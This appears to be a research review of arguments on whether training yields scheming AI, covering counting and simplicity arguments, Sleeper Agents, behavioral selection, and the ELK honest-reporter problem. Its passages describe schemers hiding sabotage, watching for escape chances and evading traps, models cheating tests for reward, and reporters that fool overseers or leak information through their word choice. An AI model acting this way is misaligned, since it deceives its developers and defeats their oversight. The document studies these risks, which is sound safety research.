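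Hubinger then applies the method to goals. He assumes that aligned and deceptive models need equally long world models and search procedures, so only their objectives differ in length. Let the simplest aligned objective take a bits. A deceptive objective takes l bits to make it a long-term goal and b more to specify which one. Suppose a is 50, l is 30 and b is 40. Any particular deceptive objective then takes 70 bits, which makes it about a million times less likely than the aligned one. But every setting of the last 40 bits gives a long-term goal, and any of these goals will lead to scheming. Together, the deceptive objectives have a weight of 2^−30, compared with 2^−50 for the aligned one, so deception is about a million times more likely.

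On this view, deception resembles the line because a short piece of logic produces the right answers throughout training. The preference for short rules that prevents overfitting may also favour deception, so Hubinger sees the rarity of overfitting as a reason to expect deception.

The conclusion follows if l is less than a, but Hubinger assumes this for the sake of the argument. Another commenter objected that the calculation allows only one non-deceptive objective. A model's world model may represent many things that closely track reward, and a model that pursued any of them would also score well. With the numbers above, a million such objectives of 50 bits each would cancel deception's lead. Hubinger agreed that the simple calculation leaves this out. He compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch errors in reasoning but can't establish whether the assumptions are true.

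### Whose measure?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the comparison with overfitting a strawman. He doubted that any serious version of the argument had ever assumed that all functions are equally likely, and noted that nearly all versions mention "complexity" and "bits". A defender of the essay replied by quoting Hubinger's remark that there are "more Pascals", which is relevant only if individual Pascals and Christs are about equally likely. Both seem partly right, because the talk discusses how many bits it takes to specify a goal but introduces those bits with a plain count.

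Greenblatt himself thought the talk was sloppy. The claim that there is only one Christ is false of a network's weights, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Greenblatt suggested reading "bits" as measuring how small a fraction of random starting weights gives a certain kind of model. Mingard and colleagues estimated this quantity for networks with seven inputs, but nobody can estimate it for schemers.

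He also sketched a reason why such a measure might favour long-term goals. A model trained by reinforcement learning probably computes many predictions about the distant future but needs only one quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly. A randomly chosen combination of the quantities it computes is therefore much more likely to reflect long-run outcomes than to match reward. This would be a good argument if models acquired goals by picking such combinations at random, but that claim about training needs evidence.

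Belrose objected to using program length at all. Belrose was willing to grant that a universal prior may be malign and could lead to scheming, but saw this as a reason not to use that prior to model deep learning, which "does not approximate Solomonoff in any meaningful sense". Belrose also denied that the prior is neutral, because it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Hubinger answered that this weighting follows from the fair coin flips that define the prior. Both descriptions are accurate, but giving equal probability to 0 and 1 on a program tape is no more obviously right for a neural network than giving equal probability to different functions.

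Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pressed Hubinger on whether anyone could count the weight settings directly. Hubinger said he would be happy to run the argument over the weights of real networks, but thought nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively. This is a large concession, because the corrected argument then has an exact measure only for Turing machines and applies only by rough analogy to the networks it is supposed to describe.

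Both sides also cited evidence about real networks. Belrose and Pope argued that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Hubinger cited the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to deceive, then found that safety training removed the deception from small models but not from large ones. Turner replied that deception researchers train in may be much harder or easier to remove than deception a model works out for itself. Because the deception was trained in, the experiments are better evidence about whether deception would last than about whether it would arise.

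### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeat the basic point that an AI may steer towards something other than what it was trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training". A critic in the continuing discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay answered that counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident the bias is close to 0.6.

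A defender, apparently Steven Byrnes, replied that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. Many more strings have the form "the goal is" followed by some word than say "the goal is helpfulness". "The goal is" is also a shorter string, and whatever happens to be in memory after it can supply the rest. This restates Hubinger's comparison of l with a in ordinary words, and it has the same gap, because someone still has to show that training leaves the end of the string to chance.

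The defender conceded that a model must have considerable ability in order to deceive its developers, and that a random network lacks that ability. But if we are asking about powerful AI, we have already assumed that training produced such abilities. He also agreed that counting is negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out a model that understands its situation and schemes.

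*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the problem of what to count, using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it, and the essay argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

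One commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals we might choose, unless we build in specific information that favours them. The essay's author answered that this counts spaces instead of goals, so it faces the same objection. The commenter then proposed the space of all possible weights of one enormous network, and guessed that only a vanishing fraction of the weights that make it superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that would build an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many clever animals with legs, because legs are useful.

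We can't tell from the count whether training favours friendliness as evolution favoured legs. The commenter largely agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the initial odds. The author accepted that a count provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers train models.

The defenders' own estimates also depend mostly on how a model is trained. A model that only predicts text has as many possible long-term goals as one trained on long real-world tasks. But Hubinger guesses that pretraining on text alone won't produce a deceptive model, partly because "predict the next word" is a simple objective. Carlsmith's 25 per cent applies only to goal-directed models trained on long tasks.

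## How many bits a scheming goal would save

The simplicity argument for scheming compares the description lengths of individual goals instead of counting the goals. Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to behave well in training, so a training process that favours goals with short descriptions can pick the shortest of a huge number. A model that behaves well for any other reason needs one of a few particular goals, and the shortest description among those may be longer. Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but thinks the difference may be tiny.

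*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope, also parodies this argument. In the parody, training should favour overfitting, because a network that overfits can output zero everywhere outside its training set, which is simpler than giving the right answers there. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to something quite different isn't simple. Description lengths support him, because the overfitting network, unlike a schemer, has to store its training answers, as in the addition example.

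### A model in three parts

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The model's length is then roughly

length of world model + length of optimisation procedure + length of goal

Hubinger assumes, as in his version of the counting argument, that only the last term differs, since any model that does well on hard and varied tasks has to understand the world and plan. A model with the developers' objective built in needs a full description of that objective. A model with a pointer to the objective needs enough bits to pick it out correctly in every situation that training covers. A schemer needs only the shortest long-term goal there is. If the developers train for a more complicated objective, the first two models need more bits but the schemer does not.

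The schemer still has to know what the developers want. According to Hubinger, it works this out from its world model each time it runs. The result appears in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, so it takes up no room in its weights. This shortens the schemer's description but increases its running time.

Carlsmith doubts that real models divide cleanly into a goal and the machinery that pursues it. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, and this may require machinery that other models lack. If the shorter goal saves 50 parameters and the extra machinery takes 200, the schemer is the more complex model.

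The developers' objective may also be short. For example, "get gold coins in this episode" need not be longer than a schemer's goal. Carlsmith cites a suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that "minimise the error in predicting the next word" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, but he doesn't see why this prediction objective should be much simpler than "get reward in this episode". A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made a similar objection. If the simplicity of the training task mattered so much, training on every page that Reddit users link to with more than three upvotes should make deception much less likely than training on a laboratory's messier collection. The commenter found this very implausible, arguing that what matters is how simple a goal is for a model that already understands the world.

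### Lines of code or parameters

Hubinger usually measures length by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. This count doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of language, and parameters are a resource that gradient descent actually has to allocate.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two reasons why training might favour simplicity. The first is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other tasks, which can raise the model's reward. The second is that training might favour simple algorithms regardless of reward, for instance because random starting weights produce them more often. He finds the first more convincing. Saving 50 parameters matters very little for the first reason but may be decisive for the second.

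### From a million parameters to fifty

Carlsmith's first estimate is for a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose it spends at most 1 per cent of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost of a concept is then at most

10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters

If a schemer's goal takes a single parameter, it saves at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity. Carlsmith considers this a generous upper limit.

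But the schemer saves less than that, because it needs the concept of honesty anyway to deceive people who value honesty. The relevant measure is how much length a goal adds to a model that already has the concept, which is the conditional complexity from the discussion of human values. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both may need no more machinery to pursue one than the other.

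A difference remains only if some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts. If the developers' goal is at position 12,634 and some long-term goal is among the first 100, the long-term goal has the shorter address. The length of an address in bits is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the position, so the long-term goal saves at least about 7 bits.

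For his second estimate, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so an efficient set of labels uses at most 50 bits per label on average. If the simplest goal that leads to good behaviour without scheming has a label of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

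Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits applies to the average label length, not to every label. If all the labels are exactly 50 bits long, no goal has an advantage. By Kraft's inequality, shortening any label makes some other label longer than 50 bits.

It also matters why a scheming goal would have a short label. Suppose the concepts are in random order, half of them (2^49) would motivate scheming, and 1,024 (2^10) would lead to good behaviour without it. The first scheming goal will be near position 2, which takes about 1 bit to specify, while the first of the 1,024 will be near position 2^40, which takes about 40. The saving of 39 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. With a random order, then, the simplicity argument repeats the counting argument in different units. It adds evidence only if something about the model's concepts puts scheming goals earlier or later than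 chance would.

### What fifty bits are worth

Under the universal prior, a saving of 50 bits makes the schemer 2^50 (about 10^15) times as probable as its rival. The odds would be the same in a model with a thousand parameters or a trillion, because both programs include the same world model and its length cancels. The fraction of a model's capacity that a goal saves therefore doesn't determine how likely training is to produce that goal.

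Trained networks need not halve a goal's probability with each bit, so the table shows the odds at some lower rates as well.

| Factor per extra bit | 10-bit saving | 50-bit saving | 10,000-bit saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 | about 10^3,010 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 to 1 | 117 to 1 | about 10^414 to 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | about 10^43 to 1 |

A saving of 10,000 bits is overwhelming at all three rates. A saving of 50 bits could be overwhelming, substantial or trivial depending on the rate, which nobody has measured for goals in a large model. Carlsmith's conclusion that the saving is negligible therefore follows if simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity, but not if training has its own bias towards short goals. Carlsmith is aware of that possibility, but he doesn't assume that gradient descent selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

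The assumption of one parameter per bit could be wrong in either direction. If 50 weights each matter separately, they add 25 to the learning coefficient. For Bayesian learning from a million independent examples, the odds are then 10^150 to 1 in favour of the solution without them, if both solutions have exactly equal loss. But the more complex solution is favoured if its loss is at least 0.00035 lower per example.

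Hubinger regards the size of the gap as crucial. He describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning developers have to supply that many bits of selection to make training favour a good model over a deceptive one. A modest technique, such as training several models and combining them, might be enough for a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 might require developers to redesign training completely. These bits measure odds, though, and they equal bits of goal length only if each extra bit of length halves a goal's probability.

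Even under the universal prior, a 50-bit difference between two goals is well below the earlier threshold of about 600 bits for their order to survive a change of language, though a shared world model would lower that threshold. A network's "language" includes its architecture and the way training has arranged its concepts, and either could reverse the order of two goals only 50 bits apart.

### The cost of planning to deceive

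A schemer does extra work that may cancel the saving, and Carlsmith lists three kinds. It has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It has to keep checking whether it can escape or seize power. It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to keep its cover story consistent.

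The first kind may take little effort for a capable model. Checking for opportunities is harder, because developers can set traps. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a country where the police watch everybody, control much of what people hear, and constantly try to trick them into breaking the law. Sabotage is harder still, because it has to be hidden. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act like any other employee, but one who damaged the work would have had to conceal the damage. A schemer can avoid this difficulty by waiting, though it may meanwhile help its developers with research that makes AI safer.

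Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation scheming takes. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the schemer uses 0.1 per cent of its computation before it starts on the task. By his first estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. He thinks it would be strange if the smaller share mattered more than the larger one, so his best guess is that the disadvantages of scheming outweigh the benefits.

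But the two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them requires a rule for converting steps into bits. Levin's speed penalty is one such rule, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. Going from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds about 0.0014 bits to a program's score, so making the goal 50 bits shorter far outweighs the extra steps. Under that rule, the schemer would have to run 2^50 times as long to lose its advantage. If training instead penalized every step equally, a penalty of 5 bits per step would let ten extra steps cancel the 50 bits.

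*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the exchange rate the central question. It compares three programs:

- An honest program stores a rule that tells it what to aim for in training, and follows it.
- A simple deceiver stores only a very short goal, and works out what its developers want each time it runs.
- A fast deceiver stores both, and checks for a sign that it has left training, such as the factors of a number too large for its developers to factor.

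The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so penalties on length and running time both favor the honest program. The simple deceiver is shorter but slower, so the comparison depends on whether storing a fact or rediscovering it adds the larger penalty. The essay suggests, as a vague intuition, that rediscovery usually adds more, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. It proposes giving a network very little computation at first and adding more only until it performs well. The honest program should then succeed before the simple deceiver has enough computation to finish reasoning.

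Hubinger expects penalties on computation to make models less useful, citing double descent. If small size stands in for speed, selecting the fastest program that fits the training data would pick a network of about the size that does worst on new data. The essay replies that developers already limit computation because it is expensive, and that a moderate limit need not hurt performance much.

Memory weakens the speed argument further. If a model can carry notes from one episode to the next, it can decide once to behave well and not repeat the reasoning in later episodes. It could also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights. Carlsmith points out that this conclusion may then take up as much space as a goal, and that gradient descent might keep it and discard the goal that led to it.

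Carlsmith also considers whether a model that cares about the task itself would be better at it. He imagines two people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he wants the wages to buy paperclips. The first seems likely to stack better, because he will develop a feel for the work. Carlsmith gives this little weight for AI systems. He adds that differences of 0.1 per cent in computation or 0.0001 per cent in parameters could easily matter less than ordinary choices, such as when to stop training or how much reasoning to let a model write out.

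### Would a model want hydrogen?

If training selects strongly for short goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a model with the shortest long-term goal. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that this is "maximise hydrogen". Training would then tend to produce models with this goal even if every task was about gold coins and hydrogen never mattered. He is sceptical of such predictions. Most accounts of scheming instead describe a goal related to training, such as getting gold things for the rest of time.

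A defender can answer that training makes some concepts simpler for the model. People find "threat" simpler than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. But the concepts that matter most in training include the developers' objective and the reward. If frequent use shortens a concept's label, it also shortens the labels for goals that compete with scheming, and the saving of up to 50 bits could disappear or change sign.

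Strong selection for simplicity also removes part of a schemer's motive. A model that behaves well to protect its goal gains nothing if training will keep replacing that goal with a shorter one. Hubinger replied to Carlsmith that such a model might behave well anyway, in case it is the kind of model that training ultimately favours. Carlsmith doubts this would persuade a model that knows its own goal isn't the simplest.

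One common explanation of why networks favour simplicity also applies poorly to goals. Regularities in the world are often simple, so a learner that prefers simple rules makes better predictions. But a long-term goal doesn't predict anything, and there is no true goal for the model to discover (unless there are objective moral facts). A bias that helps a model learn physics might still influence which goal it ends up with, but preferring a simple goal wouldn't make the model any better at its tasks.

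Hubinger applies the simplicity argument only where training has low path dependence, meaning that similar runs end in much the same place whatever happens early on. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network eventually finds the exact rule for an arithmetic task after long failing to generalise. His evidence against it is that copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after researchers trained them further on the same data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence at the time of the talk.

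He describes a different process for the case where the path does matter. A model first learns rough substitutes for what its developers want, such as a habit of looking for gold coins. Once the model understands training, gradient descent can improve its score by turning the habit into a long-term goal, which gives the model a reason to do whatever earns reward. The goal comes from whatever the model cared about earlier, regardless of whether a shorter one exists.

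### Selection for behaviour comes first

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris treat simplicity as one influence among several. A motivation becomes stronger in training if it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it. They call everything else that makes one motivation likelier than another an implicit prior. They compare combining the two to Bayes's rule, with selection for behaviour as the evidence.

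Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a score from another model. In their basic version, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward. The first is a desire for reward, or for something very close to it. The second is a long-term goal that makes the agent want influence after training, which makes it a schemer. The third is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting the scoring model to approve. An agent that honestly wants to follow instructions may earn less than the maximum, because some tests are faulty and an agent can pass them by cheating. Training can therefore select against the intended motivation, however short its description is.

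Simplicity matters among motivations that earn similar rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that it may favour both reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of special motives, because a single general motive could take fewer parameters. They consider everything the model needs to act on a motive, while Hubinger compares only the goals. Simplicity can also count against schemers. If a schemer does nothing in training except pursue reward, the circuitry that would make it stop is never used, and removing that circuitry would make the model simpler and turn the schemer into a reward-seeker.

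The other parts of the prior favour different motives. The number of long-term goals favours schemers over reward-seekers, while speed favours a patchwork most, then reward-seekers, then schemers. Pretraining favours whatever motives a model picked up from human text. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining's influence is strong in current models, many of which probably finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. They expect this influence to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning.

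Testing models before release adds another round of selection. Developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, but a schemer that wants to be released may refuse. If developers discard the models that accept, they could favour schemers even if the reward-seekers' goal has a shorter description. Schemers can also be caught, because they may mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

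*Physics of RL* (2026) models part of this picture mathematically. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that use reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific skills. The more often one approach succeeds, the more often the model uses it, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. In simulations, reasoning about reward could come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if there were enough environments, provided that it had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the task-specific skills. The boundary between starting conditions where it did and did not dominate was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

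In this model, a head start of a given number of bits has no fixed value, because varied training can overcome it. But the simulations depend on strong assumptions. One commenter pointed out that they don't penalize the time spent reasoning about reward, a penalty Carlsmith considers more important than the length of the goal. They also don't distinguish schemers from models whose final goal is reward, because both reason about reward.

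*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, adds that an AI's own reflection may turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. Culture, as well as natural selection, does a great deal to shape human motives, and AI systems that have lasting memories and exchange ideas might likewise change their goals after release. The description length of a goal at the end of training would then be a poor predictor of the system's later goals.

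## Why an honest reporter may be longer than one that imitates a human

Training can also go wrong in a system that has no goals of its own and only answers questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether such a system would learn to report what it represents as true or to imitate a human observer. Imitating the observer may take fewer bits to specify.

### A diamond in a vault

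In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and motors. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for action sequences whose videos get high ratings. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

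The predictor seems to know about the tampering, because it had to work out what would happen to the camera to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault. They hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes that nobody understands.

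To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with rules for how the probability of each depends on others. The humans' net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

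- The *direct translator* works out the human variables from the predictor's variables. It finds the points that contain diamond and checks which place on the humans' list they belong to.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If the AI has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

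*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") explains that the simulator works out its answer from the video instead of looking it up in the predictor. It makes mistakes where a person would because it reasons much as a person does. It doesn't need to want to please people, so the argument doesn't depend on the assumptions about goals that the arguments for scheming require.

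### Why better data may not separate them

When people know the right answer to every training question, the translator and the simulator both give the same answers. The training data therefore can't distinguish them, and only the learner's inductive bias can favour one over the other.

Labelling mistakes also favour the simulator, because it can reproduce them and the translator can't. Suppose people mislabel 100 of a million yes-or-no questions. Listing which labels are wrong takes about 1,500 bits, so the simulator could gain an advantage of that size under the MDL rule. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume there are no mistakes, since the problem is hard enough without them.

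"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several ways to get more informative data. One is to have a human operator tamper with the camera on purpose and label the scene afterwards. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one of them, an observer who thinks of only a few others will miss the tampering, and a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer. A reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws will answer correctly, but it will still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

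AI assistants could teach people more physics. But training a predictor to capture some regularities may take much less compute than training assistants that can explain them, so for any given amount of compute, the predictor could still capture regularities that the assistants can't explain. Another idea is to search for the Bayes net that would help people make the best predictions, then have people adopt it. But that net may have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the video itself.

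Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't record sunshine, so the developers can't check its answers about sunshine directly. An agent that predicts how the developers will evaluate each answer would earn the same rewards as an honest one. But the theorem rules out only certainty, so a strategy could still produce honest agents nearly every time.

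Researchers now apply the same distinction to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, trains a model under several levels of oversight, in the hope that the model will learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

### Where the lengths cross

The simulator has to contain the human's model of the world, a method of reasoning with it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. The length of the first two doesn't depend on how the predictor works. The translator has to describe how each human concept is represented in the predictor's variables, and this description may get longer as the predictor becomes more complicated.

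An honest reporter can easily count the people in a room if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies. Counting them is harder if the predictor represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the honest reporter's length, but they concede that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

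They work out a more exact case in the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Xu used to estimate the length of a simulated universe. The predictor tracks every cell, but people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these numbers they recognise a few kinds of object, such as one with four cells that stays still and one with five that moves diagonally.

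The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and its length grows more slowly. Suppose there are 20 kinds of object, each with n cells. Let the translator take 500 bits of general instructions and one bit for each cell it stores. Let the simulator take 10,000 bits, plus two numbers for each kind of object that need log₂ n bits each. Then

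translator = 500 + 20n

simulator = 10,000 + 40 log₂ n

| Cells in each object | Translator | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 bits | 10,266 bits | Translator shorter by 7,766 |
| 450 | 9,500 bits | 10,353 bits | Translator shorter by 853 |
| 500 | 10,500 bits | 10,359 bits | Simulator shorter by 141 |
| 10,000 | 200,500 bits | 10,532 bits | Simulator shorter by 189,968 |

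The two lengths are equal at about 493 cells. Under the universal prior, adding 50 cells to each object changes the odds from 2^853 to 1 in favour of the translator to 2^141 to 1 against it. Another reasonable language could reverse the gap of 141 bits, but not the gap of 190,000 bits.

The assumption of one bit per cell is pessimistic. A solid wall of a million cells has a very short description, and objects that keep their shape long enough to be named may well have some internal order. If so, the translator grows more slowly than the formula implies, and the crossover happens later or never.

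### Penalties on length and time

Since the data can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training produce the translator. A penalty on length works only if the translator is the shorter of the two. Training a separate reporter for each question can help, because the translator has to represent only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of its human model. With only one kind of object in the Game of Life example, the crossover moves from 493 cells to about 10,000, but the penalty still fails if the object is large enough.

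A penalty on running time looks more promising, because the simulator has to reason from the video to an answer, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, the translator needs a long time just to read them. The simulator's reasoning may also be easy for the training questions. Questions that require practically impossible inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, don't help if the predictor can't work out the answer either.

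The penalty therefore needs training questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to look up in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone will find a way to produce such questions, and they are more hopeful about this than about their other ideas.

Hubinger is more sceptical. If the penalty on time is strong enough, the fastest reporter is a lookup table of the training answers, which is useless for new questions. Preventing this requires a penalty on length too, and the translator may lose more from its length than it gains from its speed.

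Another penalty applies to reporters that wait too long to answer. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen that later tears. The predictor computes the theft before it computes the rest of the video, so the translator can answer at that point, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the tear will reveal the theft.

In other cases, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the rigging, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber takes it. A dishonest reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

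### A reporter that rolls dice

The simulator uses almost nothing from the predictor except the video. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in only one, the simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original work, ran a contest for such ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this one. A reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90 per cent sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 100 and answers "safe" if the number is 90 or less. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing about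 the diamond.

This reporter also does well on the training questions, because people are almost certain of those answers and the dice rarely change them. If the scrambling adds 100 bits, a 10,532-bit simulator grows to 10,632 bits, still far shorter than a 200,500-bit translator.

A stricter version rewards the reporter only if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Scrambled answers would be hard for the second AI to use. But a reporter could pass on information through its choice of words, or through made-up answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simple forms of this trick, because defeating those proposals required a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

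Another proposal requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until the screen goes up between two camera frames. At that point the simulator's answer changes abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answer barely changes. However, the smoothness requirement works only if similar situations have similar internal states. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state, even though the sentence now describes a completely different situation.

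### Penalising a reporter that works with any predictor

The translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and with any other predictor it would produce gibberish. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with a huge number of predictors. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

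A logarithm is used because a translator also contains information about its predictor. If we have to describe both the predictor and the reporter, a long translator may shorten the predictor's description. *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* proposes a similar idea, that the complexity of honest answering can be offset by narrowing down the possible models of humans.

A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking a few details of the predictor before each answer and outputting nonsense unless they match one particular predictor, so that it works with only that one. The checks require extra bits to describe that predictor, but not many if it has a short description. The Game of Life, for example, has only three rules, however large the board is. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the penalty can't reduce the translator's disadvantage by much more than 1,000 bits, and the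 translator is 190,000 bits longer than the simulator when each object has 10,000 cells.

A realistic predictor may not be this simple. It also has to represent which starting conditions are likely, and that information includes most of what it knows about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they consider the question unsettled.

### Checking answers against one another

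People could also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose the AI sometimes reads the same spot in its memory repeatedly. This behaviour often leads to tampering with the camera, but people who see it don't know that. When it happens, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond appears safe about half the time.

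Humans think that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so the simulator attributes half of these cases to each. It reports tampering 25 per cent of the time and a safe diamond 25 per cent of the time, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers don't show this artificial negative correlation, so penalising it would favour the translator.

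A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to remove the correlation, but it would have to know where human expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal these errors but would take a lot of computation. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, though, the reporter might find most of the relevant errors with a model only twice the size of the human's. Christiano and colleagues think a better consistency check may still exist.

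### Hubinger's circuit prior

Hubinger prefers to measure a reporter by circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute its answers, because this avoids choosing how many computation steps should count as much as one bit of description length.

Circuit size alone fails to favor the translator in the Game of Life. To detect an object, the translator has to compare every cell with the stored pattern, so the number of gates it needs is proportional to the object's size. The simulator works with block counts. If the counts become coarser as objects get larger, the simulator's circuit grows more slowly and eventually becomes the smaller of the two.

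Hubinger and a colleague therefore add a term based on how much the reporter reveals about its predictor. For a reporter R and a predictor M, let M_R be the smallest predictor with which R still gives consistent and correct answers in training. The reporter's score, which should be as low as possible, is roughly

size(R) + size(M) − size(M_R)

The translator looks up its answers in the predictor, so it needs all of M. The last two terms cancel, and its score is its own size. The simulator needs only H, the part of the predictor that models humans. The translator therefore wins if

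size(translator) < size(simulator) + size(M) − size(H)

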